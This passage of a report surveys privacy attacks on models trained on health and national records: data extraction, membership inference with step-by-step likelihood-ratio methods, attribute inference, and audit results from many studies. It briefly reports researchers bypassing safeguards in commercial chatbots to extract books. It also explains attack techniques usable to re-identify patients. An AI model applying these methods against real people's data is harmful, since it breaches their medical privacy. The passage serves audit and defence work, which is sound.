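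In an extraction attack, the attacker prompts or probes a model until it reproduces part of a training record. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a given person's record was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker uses the model to learn an unknown fact about someone whose other details they already have. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) treats membership inference as the most general kind of leak, and much of the research measures it. But it is the least useful of these attacks against a model trained on a whole population, because everyone's record is in the training data.

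### Why models memorise

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction error on each record. When thousands of records show type 2 diabetes following high blood pressure, they all push the weights in the same direction, and the model learns a general pattern that it would still learn without any one of them. Because other records don't share an unusual record's pattern, the model can predict that record better only by adjusting its weights to it in particular, which leaves a trace of one person in the model.

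Some memorisation makes models better, so developers cannot simply forbid it. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) points to theoretical work showing that when data include many rare kinds of case, a model has to fit the unusual examples in its training data to predict well for new people. Memorisation is hardest to avoid for rare diseases, which are also one of the best reasons to train on a whole population.

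A small model can memorise too. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, trained a model with about 600,000 weights on five megabytes of financial news, after adding one sentence that contained a social security number. The model was too small to store the text word for word, yet when given the sentence and the first two to four digits of the number, it completed the rest. Delphi-2M has more than three times as many weights. Memorisation began early in training, long before the model reached its best performance, so stopping sooner did not prevent it.

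Repetition in the training data increases memorisation. With one set of training settings, Carlini and colleagues could extract a sentence they had planted nine times in the data. A model trained with other settings was nearly as accurate but memorised much less.

Training for several passes through a dataset also repeats each record. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model for ten passes through its data. The AUC of their membership attack (the chance that it scores a random training example above a random example from outside the training data) rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. In another test, two passes through half the data gave an AUC of 0.744, while one pass through all of it gave 0.620.

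Training on a sample of the population exposes fewer people, but it may expose each of them more if the developer makes up for the smaller dataset by training on it more times. Delphi-2M's training used each person's history more than sixty times on average.

### Extracting training text

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues called a piece of text extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it as the most likely continuation. This definition can include text the model never memorized, because many models will repeat any text in the prompt, but it captures the worry that a model can reveal its training data. Carlini's group tested it on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had published.

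Carlini's group needed no access to GPT-2's training data for their attack. They generated hundreds of thousands of passages with the model and looked for those that it rated as far more likely than a second model did. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* that ordinary English should be likely under both models, so a large gap suggests that GPT-2 has memorised the passage. Carlini's group checked 1,800 candidates and found that 604 came from the training data. Some included names, phone numbers and email addresses.

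Developers increasingly test a model on text they know was in its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, which prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and counts a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. This can understate the risk, because an attacker may try more than once. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

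In 2025 a group that included Cooper recovered whole books, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial systems, all since superseded. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they had to bypass safeguards against such copying.

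These figures show how much a large model's weights can hold, but they are a poor guide to a patient's risk. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full and in quotation, while a patient's history may appear only once. Even for published books, most of the group's experiments recovered 10% or less.

Extraction is also harder to recognise in a model of coded events. Generated text almost never matches fifty tokens of training text exactly by chance, but "high blood pressure, then type 2 diabetes" describes many people. If Delphi-2M generated that sequence, we could not tell from that whether Maria, whose history includes both, was in its training data. A match is stronger evidence when it includes a rare diagnosis, or several events at ages that are correct to the day.

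### Measuring memorisation with planted secrets

Developers can test a model for memorisation before release by planting a random number in its training data, a method that Carlini and colleagues introduced in *The Secret Sharer*. The developer adds a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017", called a canary, and then trains the model. General patterns in the data cannot help to predict a random number, so a model that assigns the planted number a higher probability than other random numbers has memorised it.

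To measure this, the developer works out how likely the model finds the sentence with each possible number in it, and ranks the numbers from most to least likely. The canary's exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so the maximum exposure is log₂ of a billion, or about 29.9. The planted number in the test by Carlini and colleagues reached this maximum because it ranked first. The model gave the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit, about a fifteenth of the planted number's probability. A number ranked 1,000th would have an exposure of about 20, and one in the middle of the list, as expected by chance, would have an exposure of 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

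The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) notes, so the same score can mean different things. If the secret is one of 1,000 diagnosis codes, an exposure of 10 means the model ranks the true code first. If it is a nine-digit number, the model still ranks nearly a million candidates above it at that score. Measuring exposure is still more sensitive than waiting for the model to produce the secret, because it detects small increases in the secret's probability.

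Canaries are less informative for the kind of model a state would train. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) studies models that predict where someone will go next from a sequence of places, much as Delphi-2M predicts the next diagnosis. Such a model is supposed to learn from real people's movements, whereas a canary is useless for its task. Every sequence is also sensitive, so a single score for the whole model can hide what happens to individuals.

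Kouam and colleagues compared each person's real movements with realistic alternatives based on people with similar habits. On three public datasets of 6,132 to 99,610 users, they found strong signs of memorisation in up to 85% of the training sequences, depending on the model and data. Sequences that a model had memorised more strongly took fewer attempts to reconstruct. These results did not correlate with the models' canary scores.

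Research has also found that models memorised people with regular routines more than people with varied ones. Repetition may explain this apparent exception to the rule that rare records are most at risk, since a daily commute repeats the same steps many times. A government training a model on border crossings or benefit claims should therefore not assume that only unusual people are exposed. A good result on a canary test, which checks whether a model has memorised planted records, would be weak reassurance.

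### Testing whether a record was in the data

Suppose an attacker has Maria's record and wants to know whether a hospital model was trained on it. The attacker could check how well the model predicts her outcome, since training improves predictions for the records it uses. This test is unreliable because a typical patient gets good predictions either way. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tried it on a model that classifies photographs. The test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of photographs it rated most likely to be in the training data.

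"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" introduces the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which accounts for how hard each record is to predict. Suppose the model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and Maria did return.

1. The attacker trains many reference models on similar data, half of them with Maria's record and half without.
2. Each reference model gives a probability p that she will return. The attacker converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which the results roughly follow a normal curve.
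3. The attacker calculates the mean and standard deviation of each group, which gives two normal curves.
4. The attacker queries the target model about Maria and compares the heights of the two curves at its answer.

Suppose the models trained with her record average 2 on this scale, a probability of 88%, and those trained without it average 0, or 50%. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives 95%, or about 3 on the scale, that result is about 55 times as likely with her record in the training data as without it. Her record was therefore very probably in the data, unless there was strong reason beforehand to think otherwise. If the model gives 82%, or about 1.5, the result is only 2.7 times as likely with her record as without it.

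An auditor may want to know how exposed Maria's record is on average, over all the models that someone might train in this way. Knolle and colleagues calculate this as

Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation for models trained with the record, μ_out and σ_out are the same quantities for models trained without it, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

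The formula gives the chance that a model picked at random from the first group has a higher result than one picked at random from the second. The difference between their results also follows a normal curve, with mean μ_in − μ_out and variance σ_in² + σ_out², so this is the chance that the difference is above zero. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) explains that this chance is an AUC. For Maria it is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41), or about 0.92.

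Even with a score that high, the attacker will rarely be certain that the model was trained on her record. To keep false alarms to 0.1%, they could treat only answers above 3.09 on the scale as evidence that it was, and about 14% of the models trained with her record would produce such an answer.

Carlini and colleagues argue that auditors should measure attacks at low false-alarm rates. They compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone. Knolle and colleagues go further and ask for a score for each patient, because some patients in medical datasets were almost perfectly identifiable even though the average was close to guessing.

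The method assumes that the results follow normal curves. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) tested this assumption for a related attack and found that the attack weakened gradually as the results moved further from normal curves.

Large language models have been fairly resistant to membership inference. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and a billion weights, and the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. Models can become more vulnerable when a developer adapts them to a small specialised dataset, such as one hospital's notes. Aroua and colleagues cite an attack on adapted models with an AUC of about 0.9.

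Hayes and colleagues also found that identifying a record as training data is much easier than extracting it. Of the 1,000 examples their attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. They estimated that an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of making the model reproduce even the easiest of these.

### How often a positive answer is right

How far an attacker can rely on a positive answer depends on what share of the people tested have records in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests a million people, of whom 1%, or 10,000, are in the data, and the attack catches 10% of members with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 1,000 members and wrongly flags 990 of the other 990,000 people, so about half of its positive answers are right.

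In general, if π is the share of people in the training data, the share of positive answers that are right is

π × catch rate / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

The same attack would be right 92% of the time if 10% of the people were in the data, and 99% of the time if half were. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) criticises earlier evaluations for assuming that half the people were in the data, which makes attacks look more reliable than they would usually be.

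They also found that attackers struggle to control their false-alarm rate, because an outsider has to choose the cut-off using their own reference models, and it may not suit the target. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.001% on an image classifier trained with standard precautions against overfitting (fitting the training data much better than new data), and got 0.033% on average. The attack was right about 91% of the records it flagged as training data when 10% of the candidates were in the training data, and 67% when 1% were. Models trained with fewer precautions stayed vulnerable in both cases.

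This gives people some deniability, but not much. A list on which half the names are right may be enough for a blackmailer or a journalist, who can check it by other means. An attacker may also already have information that raises the odds that a particular person is in the data. UK Biobank's volunteers make up less than 1% of the British population, but a colleague who once heard Maria mention a blood sample for a research study would start with a much higher estimate of the chance that she is one of them.

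### When everyone's record is in the data

As the share of the population in the training data approaches 100%, a finding that someone's record was included becomes more reliable but less informative. If the data cover everyone, the attacker can say that Maria's record is included without querying the model. For a model trained on Denmark's registers, membership reveals roughly that she lived in Denmark. For Foresight, it would have revealed that she had a GP and had not told the practice to exclude her record.

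Knolle and colleagues accept that revealing a person's membership in the training data may be harmless when a model is trained on the general population. They contrast this with a model that predicts how well cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy, where membership reveals that a person has cancer. States also train models on narrow groups, such as the Swedish and Danish patients with schizophrenia in the heart disease study. If a model were trained on everyone investigated for benefit fraud, membership would reveal that a person had been investigated.

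When a model is trained on a whole population, everyone is in the data, so the danger is that someone learns what a record contains. An attacker can try to find out by running membership inference on several versions of the same record. Suppose they know all of Maria's history except whether she was once admitted to a psychiatric hospital. They can write one version with the admission and one without, and test which looks more like a training record, since only one of them was in the data.

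### Attribute inference and ordinary prediction

That test is a form of attribute inference, which is easy to confuse with doctors' everyday use of medical models to estimate unknown facts about a patient from known ones.

Memorisation differs from ordinary prediction in that the model's answer depends on the person's own record. Suppose a model trained without Maria's record gives a 20% chance that she has been treated for depression, the rate among people with her other diagnoses. If the same model trained with her record gives 60%, the extra 40 points come from memorisation. The 20% is ordinary prediction, which she could not have prevented by opting out.

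A model's prediction about a person may come from that person's own record or from patterns in other people's records. An auditor can tell which only by comparing people in the training data with similar people outside it, or by training a second model without their records. If a state trains on everyone's records, nobody is left for the comparison, so the developer has to hold some people's records back before training starts. An attacker doesn't need to know the source, since an insurer who wanted to avoid people with depression could act on either kind of prediction.

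A model's predictions can also reveal information about a person without any memorisation. Officials who check statistics call one version of this class disclosure, where a published result reveals something about every member of a group. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) applies the idea to trained models and concludes that a model carries this risk if it is completely confident in its predictions. If the training data included twelve people in a district with a certain rare condition, and all twelve had HIV, a model might predict with near certainty that a thirteenth person with the condition did too, even though that person's record was never in the data.

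Opting out protects Maria from memorisation but not from class disclosure. To prevent class disclosure, a developer would have to limit what the model can predict about small groups, or limit who may use it.

### What an attacker needs

| Attack | What the attacker must have already | What they need from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Often the opening of the record, sometimes nothing | Usually many queries |
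| Membership inference | The person's record or a large part of it, and similar data to train reference models | As little as one query, if the answer includes a probability |
| Attribute inference | The record except for the missing fact | A probability for each possible value of that fact |
| Reconstruction from training updates | A way to see the updates during federated learning | The changes to the weights that each record holder sends |

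Similar data may be the hardest requirement for an attacker to meet for national records, because the state holds most of them. But attackers could train reference models on the copies of UK Biobank's data and the Australian claims that people have already downloaded. LiRA works best with a hundred or more reference models, but a later method, RMIA, can work with one or two. Knolle and colleagues used RMIA with a single model that someone else had already trained.

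Federated learning leaves the records with their holders, but the model updates each holder sends can reveal training data, as Aroua and colleagues explain. Federated learning also does nothing to stop attacks on the finished model.

Jebreel and Sánchez report that membership inference attacks that use a model's internals, such as its weights, do only slightly better than attacks that use its answers. For extraction and attribute inference, the main advantage of having the weights is that nobody can supervise the attacker. A state that keeps a model on its own servers can limit the number of queries, log them and cut off a suspicious user. Someone who has downloaded the weights can try every possible value for every person they are interested in without being noticed.

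The state could also have the model give only a category, such as "high risk", without a probability. That would make membership and attribute inference harder, but it is a weaker defence for a model that generates whole sequences. Ahmed and colleagues extracted the books from commercial systems that returned only text.

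## How much do attacks on models trained on health records reveal?

Attacks on medical models have revealed little about most patients but a great deal about a few. The worst leaks come from language models trained on doctors' notes, which can reproduce passages of a patient's file word for word. Models trained on coded events, the kind a state is most likely to build from national records, have leaked much less, but researchers have tested only a few.

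### The average patient and the exposed few

An auditor usually trains one model, attacks every record in the dataset and reports the average success. In June 2026 Knolle and colleagues published an audit in *Nature* that scored each patient separately. They used seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye scans, heart tracings and emergency department records. For every dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so each patient's data was used to train about 100 of them. For each patient, they measured how easily an attacker could tell the models trained on that patient's data from the others by querying them about that patient.

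The models were ordinary, with about 1.5 million weights each and the usual precautions against overfitting. On average, the membership inference attack did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a few patients for whom it was almost always right. A hospital that published only the average would have wrongly reported that its model was safe.

Knolle and colleagues gave each patient the highest score among their records, because identifying one X-ray identifies the patient. This inflates the scores a little. Askari and Golnari repeated the 200-model design on chest X-rays. When they shuffled the membership lists at random as a check, 1% of patients still scored above about 0.61 by luck, so luck does not explain scores of 0.95.

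The number of highly exposed patients rose steeply when Knolle and colleagues trained more powerful models on the skin photographs:

| Model | Image size in pixels | Patients with a score of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

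Knolle and colleagues attribute the rise to model capacity, but that explains only part of it. The last two rows describe the same design with almost the same number of weights, so a hundredfold increase came from training it on more detailed images. They also kept the training settings they had tuned for the small network, which may not have suited the large ones. And the dataset does not say which photographs belong to the same person, so they counted each one as a separate patient. Still, the most accurate skin model, which a hospital would want to use, also leaked the most. On the much larger chest X-ray dataset, exposure also grew with model size, but from a lower level, and the transformers were less accurate than the simpler networks.

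Training for longer can harm privacy as much as adding weights. Askari and Golnari took a published image model, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small network to turn its output into diagnoses. After five passes through the data, the attack's average AUC was 0.694 and about 3% of patients scored 0.9 or more. After thirty passes, the average was 0.907 and 59% of patients scored that high, but the diagnoses were no more accurate. The published model had already been trained on the same X-rays, so these figures are probably near the top of the range.

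An attacker might not need the whole record. Knolle and colleagues blanked out all but 20 of the 64 facts in each emergency department record, keeping those an outsider could plausibly learn, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The attack weakened overall, but some patients remained highly exposed. The researchers did not test attackers who hold a model's weights because they assumed careful deployment would prevent this. A state that publishes its model's weights, or lets a developer download them, can't rely on that assumption.

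### Whose records are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records with the highest scores to the dataset as a whole. In the emergency department data, records of Medicaid patients appeared in that group 126% more often than expected, those of Black patients 31% more often, and those of cancer patients 18% more often.

A Medicaid patient's record had about a 2.3% chance of being in the most exposed 1%. For mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer, the chance of being in the most exposed 1% was about one in eight, nearly thirteen times the expected rate. The models had been trained only to grade breast density, without labels showing which images contained a suspected tumour.

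The rarity of these records appears to be only part of the explanation. Most of the over-represented groups made up less than a fifth of their dataset, but the correlation between a group's size and its exposure was only weak to moderate. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues found memorisation in every medical image model they adapted to private data, but the rarest class of image was not the most memorised.

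Askari and Golnari offer a better account of which patients are exposed. They measured how strongly each model's internal data encoded a patient's sex, race and age, and tested whether this predicted the patient's exposure. It did not in any of 72 comparisons on the main X-ray dataset. An unusual combination of findings, or an image unlike most others, did help to predict exposure. When they removed the demographic information that a simple model could read, the attack worked just as well. The removal was incomplete, because a more complex model could still recover sex almost perfectly. Even so, a government should not expect to protect minority patients by deleting the ethnicity column, and without that column it could no longer check whether they are more exposed.

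One advantage of national records is that they should make some of these groups less rare. But Knolle and colleagues worry about a vicious circle in which minority patients come to trust medical AI less and contribute less data, which would leave those still in the data more exposed. An opt-out could have this effect if refusals cluster in particular communities.

The harm from revealing that someone's record was in the training data depends on what else that fact discloses. Moritz Knolle, the audit's first author, gives a hypothetical example in Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). Someone who let researchers use their data recovers from cancer and applies for private insurance years later. If the insurer learns that a tumour model was trained on that person's record, it can raise the premium without saying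 why. For a model trained on an entire population, membership reveals almost nothing, so the audit is useful mainly as a measure of how strongly the weights retain individual records. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the patients who are easiest to detect are also the easiest to extract information about.

### Models that predict a patient's next event

Among published tests, *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) examines the model most like those that states are building. The team turned the hospital histories of 228,508 patients into sequences of coded events, much like Maria's, and trained a model with 49.5 million weights to predict the next event. The histories came from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified Boston hospital database that researchers can apply to use. The team kept about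 57,000 other patients out of the training data for comparison.

The researchers first gave the model up to 400 entries from a patient's history and had it write the next 100. The more entries it was given, the better it did, and this was nearly as true for patients outside the training data as for those in it. With the longest openings, it scored 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher on the training patients.

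Stibbe and colleagues next tested whether the model would reveal depression diagnoses. They took 300 patients from the training data and 300 others, all with a recorded diagnosis of depression, and found the shortest opening of each patient's history that no other history in the training data shared. They removed any mention of depression from these openings and had the model continue each one 20 times. In the version of the model that predicted best, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. The model was predicting depression from similar histories, and having trained on a patient's record did not make it more likely to reveal the diagnosis.

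The last test used canaries, random secrets planted in the training data that a model can recover only from memory. In a second copy of the model's training data, each patient's history ended with a letter, A or B, chosen at random. The AUC for training patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the model's best point, and stayed at about 0.5 for other patients. To check that the test could detect serious memorisation, Stibbe and colleagues also overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, and it recovered those patients' letters perfectly.

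These results are less reassuring than they look. The depression test checked whether the model produced the diagnosis within 1,000 entries, but in some patients it came later. A determined attacker would instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the same history with and without the diagnosis. The figure of 0.549 is also an average, a type of measure the *Nature* audit found very misleading. Stibbe and colleagues report that the model noticeably favoured the right letter for 3.6% more of the training patients than expected by chance. They did not train the many copies of the model needed to show whether certain patients are exposed every time.

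Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) proposed a fuller set of tests in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* and tried them on EHRMamba2, another model trained on the MIMIC-IV histories.

| What the test examines | Result |
|---|---|
| How closely generated histories match a patient's real one | Closer with longer openings; the best matches were mostly routine laboratory tests |
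| Whether the model produces a sensitive diagnosis missing from the prompt | AUC of 0.55 to 0.62 from age alone, 0.72 to 0.75 from 50 codes |
| Whether a second model can read diagnoses from the first one's internal data | About 0.5, no better than guessing |
| Whether a patient was in the training data | No significant difference |
| Whether the prediction survives a change in the patient's age | It changed gradually with age in the examples shown |
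| Whether patients with rare conditions are more exposed | Two worrying cases |

The second row is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that has read 50 codes from someone's file should be able to make informed guesses about the rest. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations, and they flagged this as possible memorisation because the prompt contained so little. A doctor might well have suspected alcohol abuse too. The test with altered ages is meant to settle such cases, because a memorised prediction should disappear when the patient's details change. But age is medically relevant as well as identifying, so a prediction based on medical knowledge can also change with age. Comparing the results with those for patients outside the training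 data, as Stibbe and colleagues did throughout, separates memorisation from medical inference more cleanly.

Both groups nevertheless found that an attacker with little information about a patient could not learn much from the model. Given only a patient's age, EHRMamba2 never predicted a sensitive diagnosis often enough to pass the threshold that Tonekaboni and colleagues set.

### Models trained on doctors' notes

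In 2021, Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on hospital notes and tried to make it link patients' names to their conditions. These simple probes recovered nothing meaningful, according to *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026). Language models have since become thousands of times larger and now write whole passages, whereas BERT mainly filled in missing words.

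In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) adapted language models to diagnose disease using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. When prompted with the beginnings of those records, the models reproduced 3,192 items of protected information, the identifying details that American law requires hospitals to guard. People who read 200 of the outputs found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive material that the legal definition doesn't cover, such as family relationships and details of treatment.

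Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a medical version of Meta's Llama 2 trained further on hospital notes. Prompted with 50 tokens from those notes, it reproduced a run of 30 tokens verbatim in 15% of cases. The ordinary Llama 2 did so in 0.1%, so the medical training was responsible. Adapting a model to a new task afterwards did not reliably remove what it had memorised, and in one case 87% of it survived. A developer who receives a model that has memorised patients' details from a state, and trains it further for another purpose, may therefore pass those details on.

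An attacker who has the opening of someone's medical notes has already breached their privacy, so these tests provide little evidence about what a stranger or a curious neighbour could learn. To address this, Ronaghi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available language model, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small American family practices. They wrote prompts for attackers who knew progressively more, and measured how well the resulting text separated patients with a sensitive diagnosis from similar patients without one.

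| What the attacker knows | AUC for abortion | AUC for HIV | Average over six diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| The same and the patient's name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same and some of their medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| The same and the reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

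The jump comes with the fourth row, which lists details that could all appear in an appointment reminder and includes nothing medical. Given these details, the model copied from the patient's real notes in 96% of attempts, drawing on nearly three different notes on average. Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same prompts for patients outside the training data and found no difference between the two groups when attackers had only public facts. With appointment details, the average AUC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data, so most of what these attackers learned came from the model's memory of that data.

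Several features of the experiment make this close to a worst case. The notes still contained names, and Ronaghi and colleagues trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. Half of the patients in each test had the diagnosis, which makes the attack look more accurate than it would be in practice. When the model attributed an abortion to a patient, it was right 98% of the time, but only 7.8% of the patients in the training data had had one. At that rate the same attack would be right about four times in five, which would still not deter an abusive partner.

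The amount of text a model copies can also overstate the harm. Over a third of the text the model reproduced was standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one person's notes. But doctors often paste old notes into new ones, which makes the private parts easier to memorise because the model sees the same history several times. Removing exact duplicates would not be enough to prevent this. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a slightly altered copy can add up to 80% as much to memorisation as an identical one.

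One clinical language model did much better under attack. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, which answers questions about patients' records, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 pairs from outside it. The AUC was only 0.54, and rewording the questions made no difference. But the attack was mild. It relied on how well the model predicted each answer, without reference models for comparison, and it averaged over all the questions. Names had also been removed from the data beforehand, whereas the attack on the family-practice notes relied on names.

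A government can avoid much of this risk by leaving out free text, as the team behind England's national Foresight model did. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, since a lot of what doctors know about a patient is never coded.

### When an attack recognises the hospital

Some of the highest scores in this literature may have little to do with memorisation. Attacks also now require few resources. Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download from the software library TorchXRayVision. They had no access to the models' training process and used a single reference model that someone else had trained on other X-rays. The attack ran on an ordinary computer and still reached an AUC of 0.61 against one model and 0.65 against the other.

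However, the images used in training came from a different hospital than the images they were compared with: Stanford and Boston for one model, and the other way round for the second. An attacker might therefore score above 0.5 by noticing differences between the hospitals' scanners or patients, without detecting whether any individual was in the training data. Knolle and colleagues reasonably reply that a real attacker would face the same mixture. It is still unclear how much of the 0.61 would remain if the patients being compared came from the same hospital.

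The same objection applies with more force to *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026). The encoders in this study turn heart tracings into lists of numbers that other software can use. Wang and colleagues trained four kinds of encoder on each of five public collections and tried to tell whose tracings had been used in training. On two small collections, an attacker who could see the numbers identified every participant with no errors for two of the four encoders. On the largest collection, the highest AUC was 0.69.

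All of the non-participants in these tests came from other collections, with different recording equipment. Wang and colleagues admit that the attack may therefore have detected which collection a record came from rather than whether the model was trained on it, but argue that learning which institution someone attended is itself a privacy risk. That is much less true of a national health service than of a heart clinic. The collections were also small. Several of the reported catch rates, such as 83.3% and 66.7%, look like five people in six or two in three. Wang and colleagues set the attack to raise false alarms for 1% of non-participants, a rate no one can measure on a few people.

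### Why the results differ

The *Nature* audit tested whether any patient is badly exposed, while Stibbe and colleagues tested whether patients are exposed in general, so both findings can be right. In both studies, the attacks' average success was close to guessing.

The amount of data per weight also differs enormously between the studies. A crude way to compare them is to divide the number of weights by the number of patients in the training data:

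| Model | Patients | Weights per patient | What the attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knolle and colleagues, emergency department | About 100,000 | About 15 | Average near guessing, a few patients highly exposed |
| Stibbe and colleagues, hospital histories | 228,508 | About 220 | Weak memorisation on average |
| Ronaghi and colleagues, family-practice notes | 26,948 | About 330,000 | Word-for-word copying |

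The ratio of weights to patients overstates the risk for language models, because most of their weights hold general knowledge of language rather than information about patients. With the skin photographs, exposure also rose a hundredfold while the ratio stayed the same. Still, a model with few weights per patient has less room to store details about individuals. Foresight has 243 million weights for up to 57 million people, or about four each, and Delphi-2M has five or six. If the pattern holds, both should leak very little on average.

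The first row shows why that would not settle the question. Even with about 15 weights per patient, the emergency department model left some people almost perfectly identifiable. If one person in 100,000 were that exposed in a model trained on 57 million people's records, an average would not reveal the 570 people affected, who would probably include some with the rarest and most sensitive histories.

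Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what the attacker already knows. Attackers with only public facts about a patient learned almost nothing in any of these experiments, but those who had an appointment reminder, a set of vital signs or half a medical file learned a good deal more in some of them. The attackers a state should worry about often know more than public facts, since a relative, an employer or another government department may know a person's movements and appointments in detail.

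### Who could audit a state's model?

Audits have been rare partly because they need specialists, and AI agents can now do some of that work. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three AI models a trained clinical prediction model, its data and a written specification for four tests, including a membership inference attack. The agents had to write all the code and combine the results into a single score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 runs, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, succeeded in 11.

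All three models are well behind today's best, so agents can certainly carry out a prescribed audit of a small model unaided. The experiment did not test whether agents can decide what to look for, because someone else had chosen the attacks, written down the steps and worked out the right answer in advance. The membership attack was also the older kind that reports only an average, so an agent that followed the specification perfectly would have missed every exposed patient in the *Nature* audit.

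For some models, computing power is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Knolle and colleagues estimate that their entire study would take about 900 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. Delphi-2M is not much bigger than the models they audited, so its developers could probably also train 200 copies. But Foresight took four days to train on eight chips, so training 200 copies, each on half the population, would occupy those chips for roughly 400 days.

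Nearly all the evidence comes from a few American datasets. Most of these studies took all or part of their data from MIMIC, which covers one Boston hospital group, and several used Stanford's X-rays. Researchers use these datasets because, as Tonekaboni and colleagues explain, an outsider can test for memorisation only by knowing what was in the training data, and most medical models are trained on private records. But patients in an emergency department or intensive care unit have long files full of laboratory results, whereas a national register holds a few lines on most people and goes back decades. It is hard to say which kind of data would leak more, and no one seems to have tested this.

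No attack audit of a state's whole-population model appears to have been published. The closest earlier work Stibbe and colleagues found was Tonekaboni and colleagues' tests on patients of the same Boston hospital. Outsiders could not audit England's national Foresight model, because it and its records are locked in NHS England's environment. The team inside could do much of the audit without training a new model. They had already set aside patients to test the model's predictions, and they need only those patients to repeat the reconstruction and depression tests on 57 million people's records.

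## Which training methods limit leakage, and what do they cost?

Differential privacy is the only widely used training method that puts a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any person in its data. It makes models less accurate, often most of all for small groups of patients. Other methods, such as removing duplicate records or training on artificial ones, have smaller drawbacks and can reduce leakage, but developers who rely on them have to test each finished model to see whether they worked.

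### What differential privacy promises

Suppose a state trained its model twice, once with Maria's record and once without it. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. The process is differentially private if any given result is almost as likely with her record as without it. Someone who studies the finished model then can't learn much about whether her record was used.

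Formally, let M be the training process, D and D′ any two datasets that differ by one record, and S any set of possible results. The process satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

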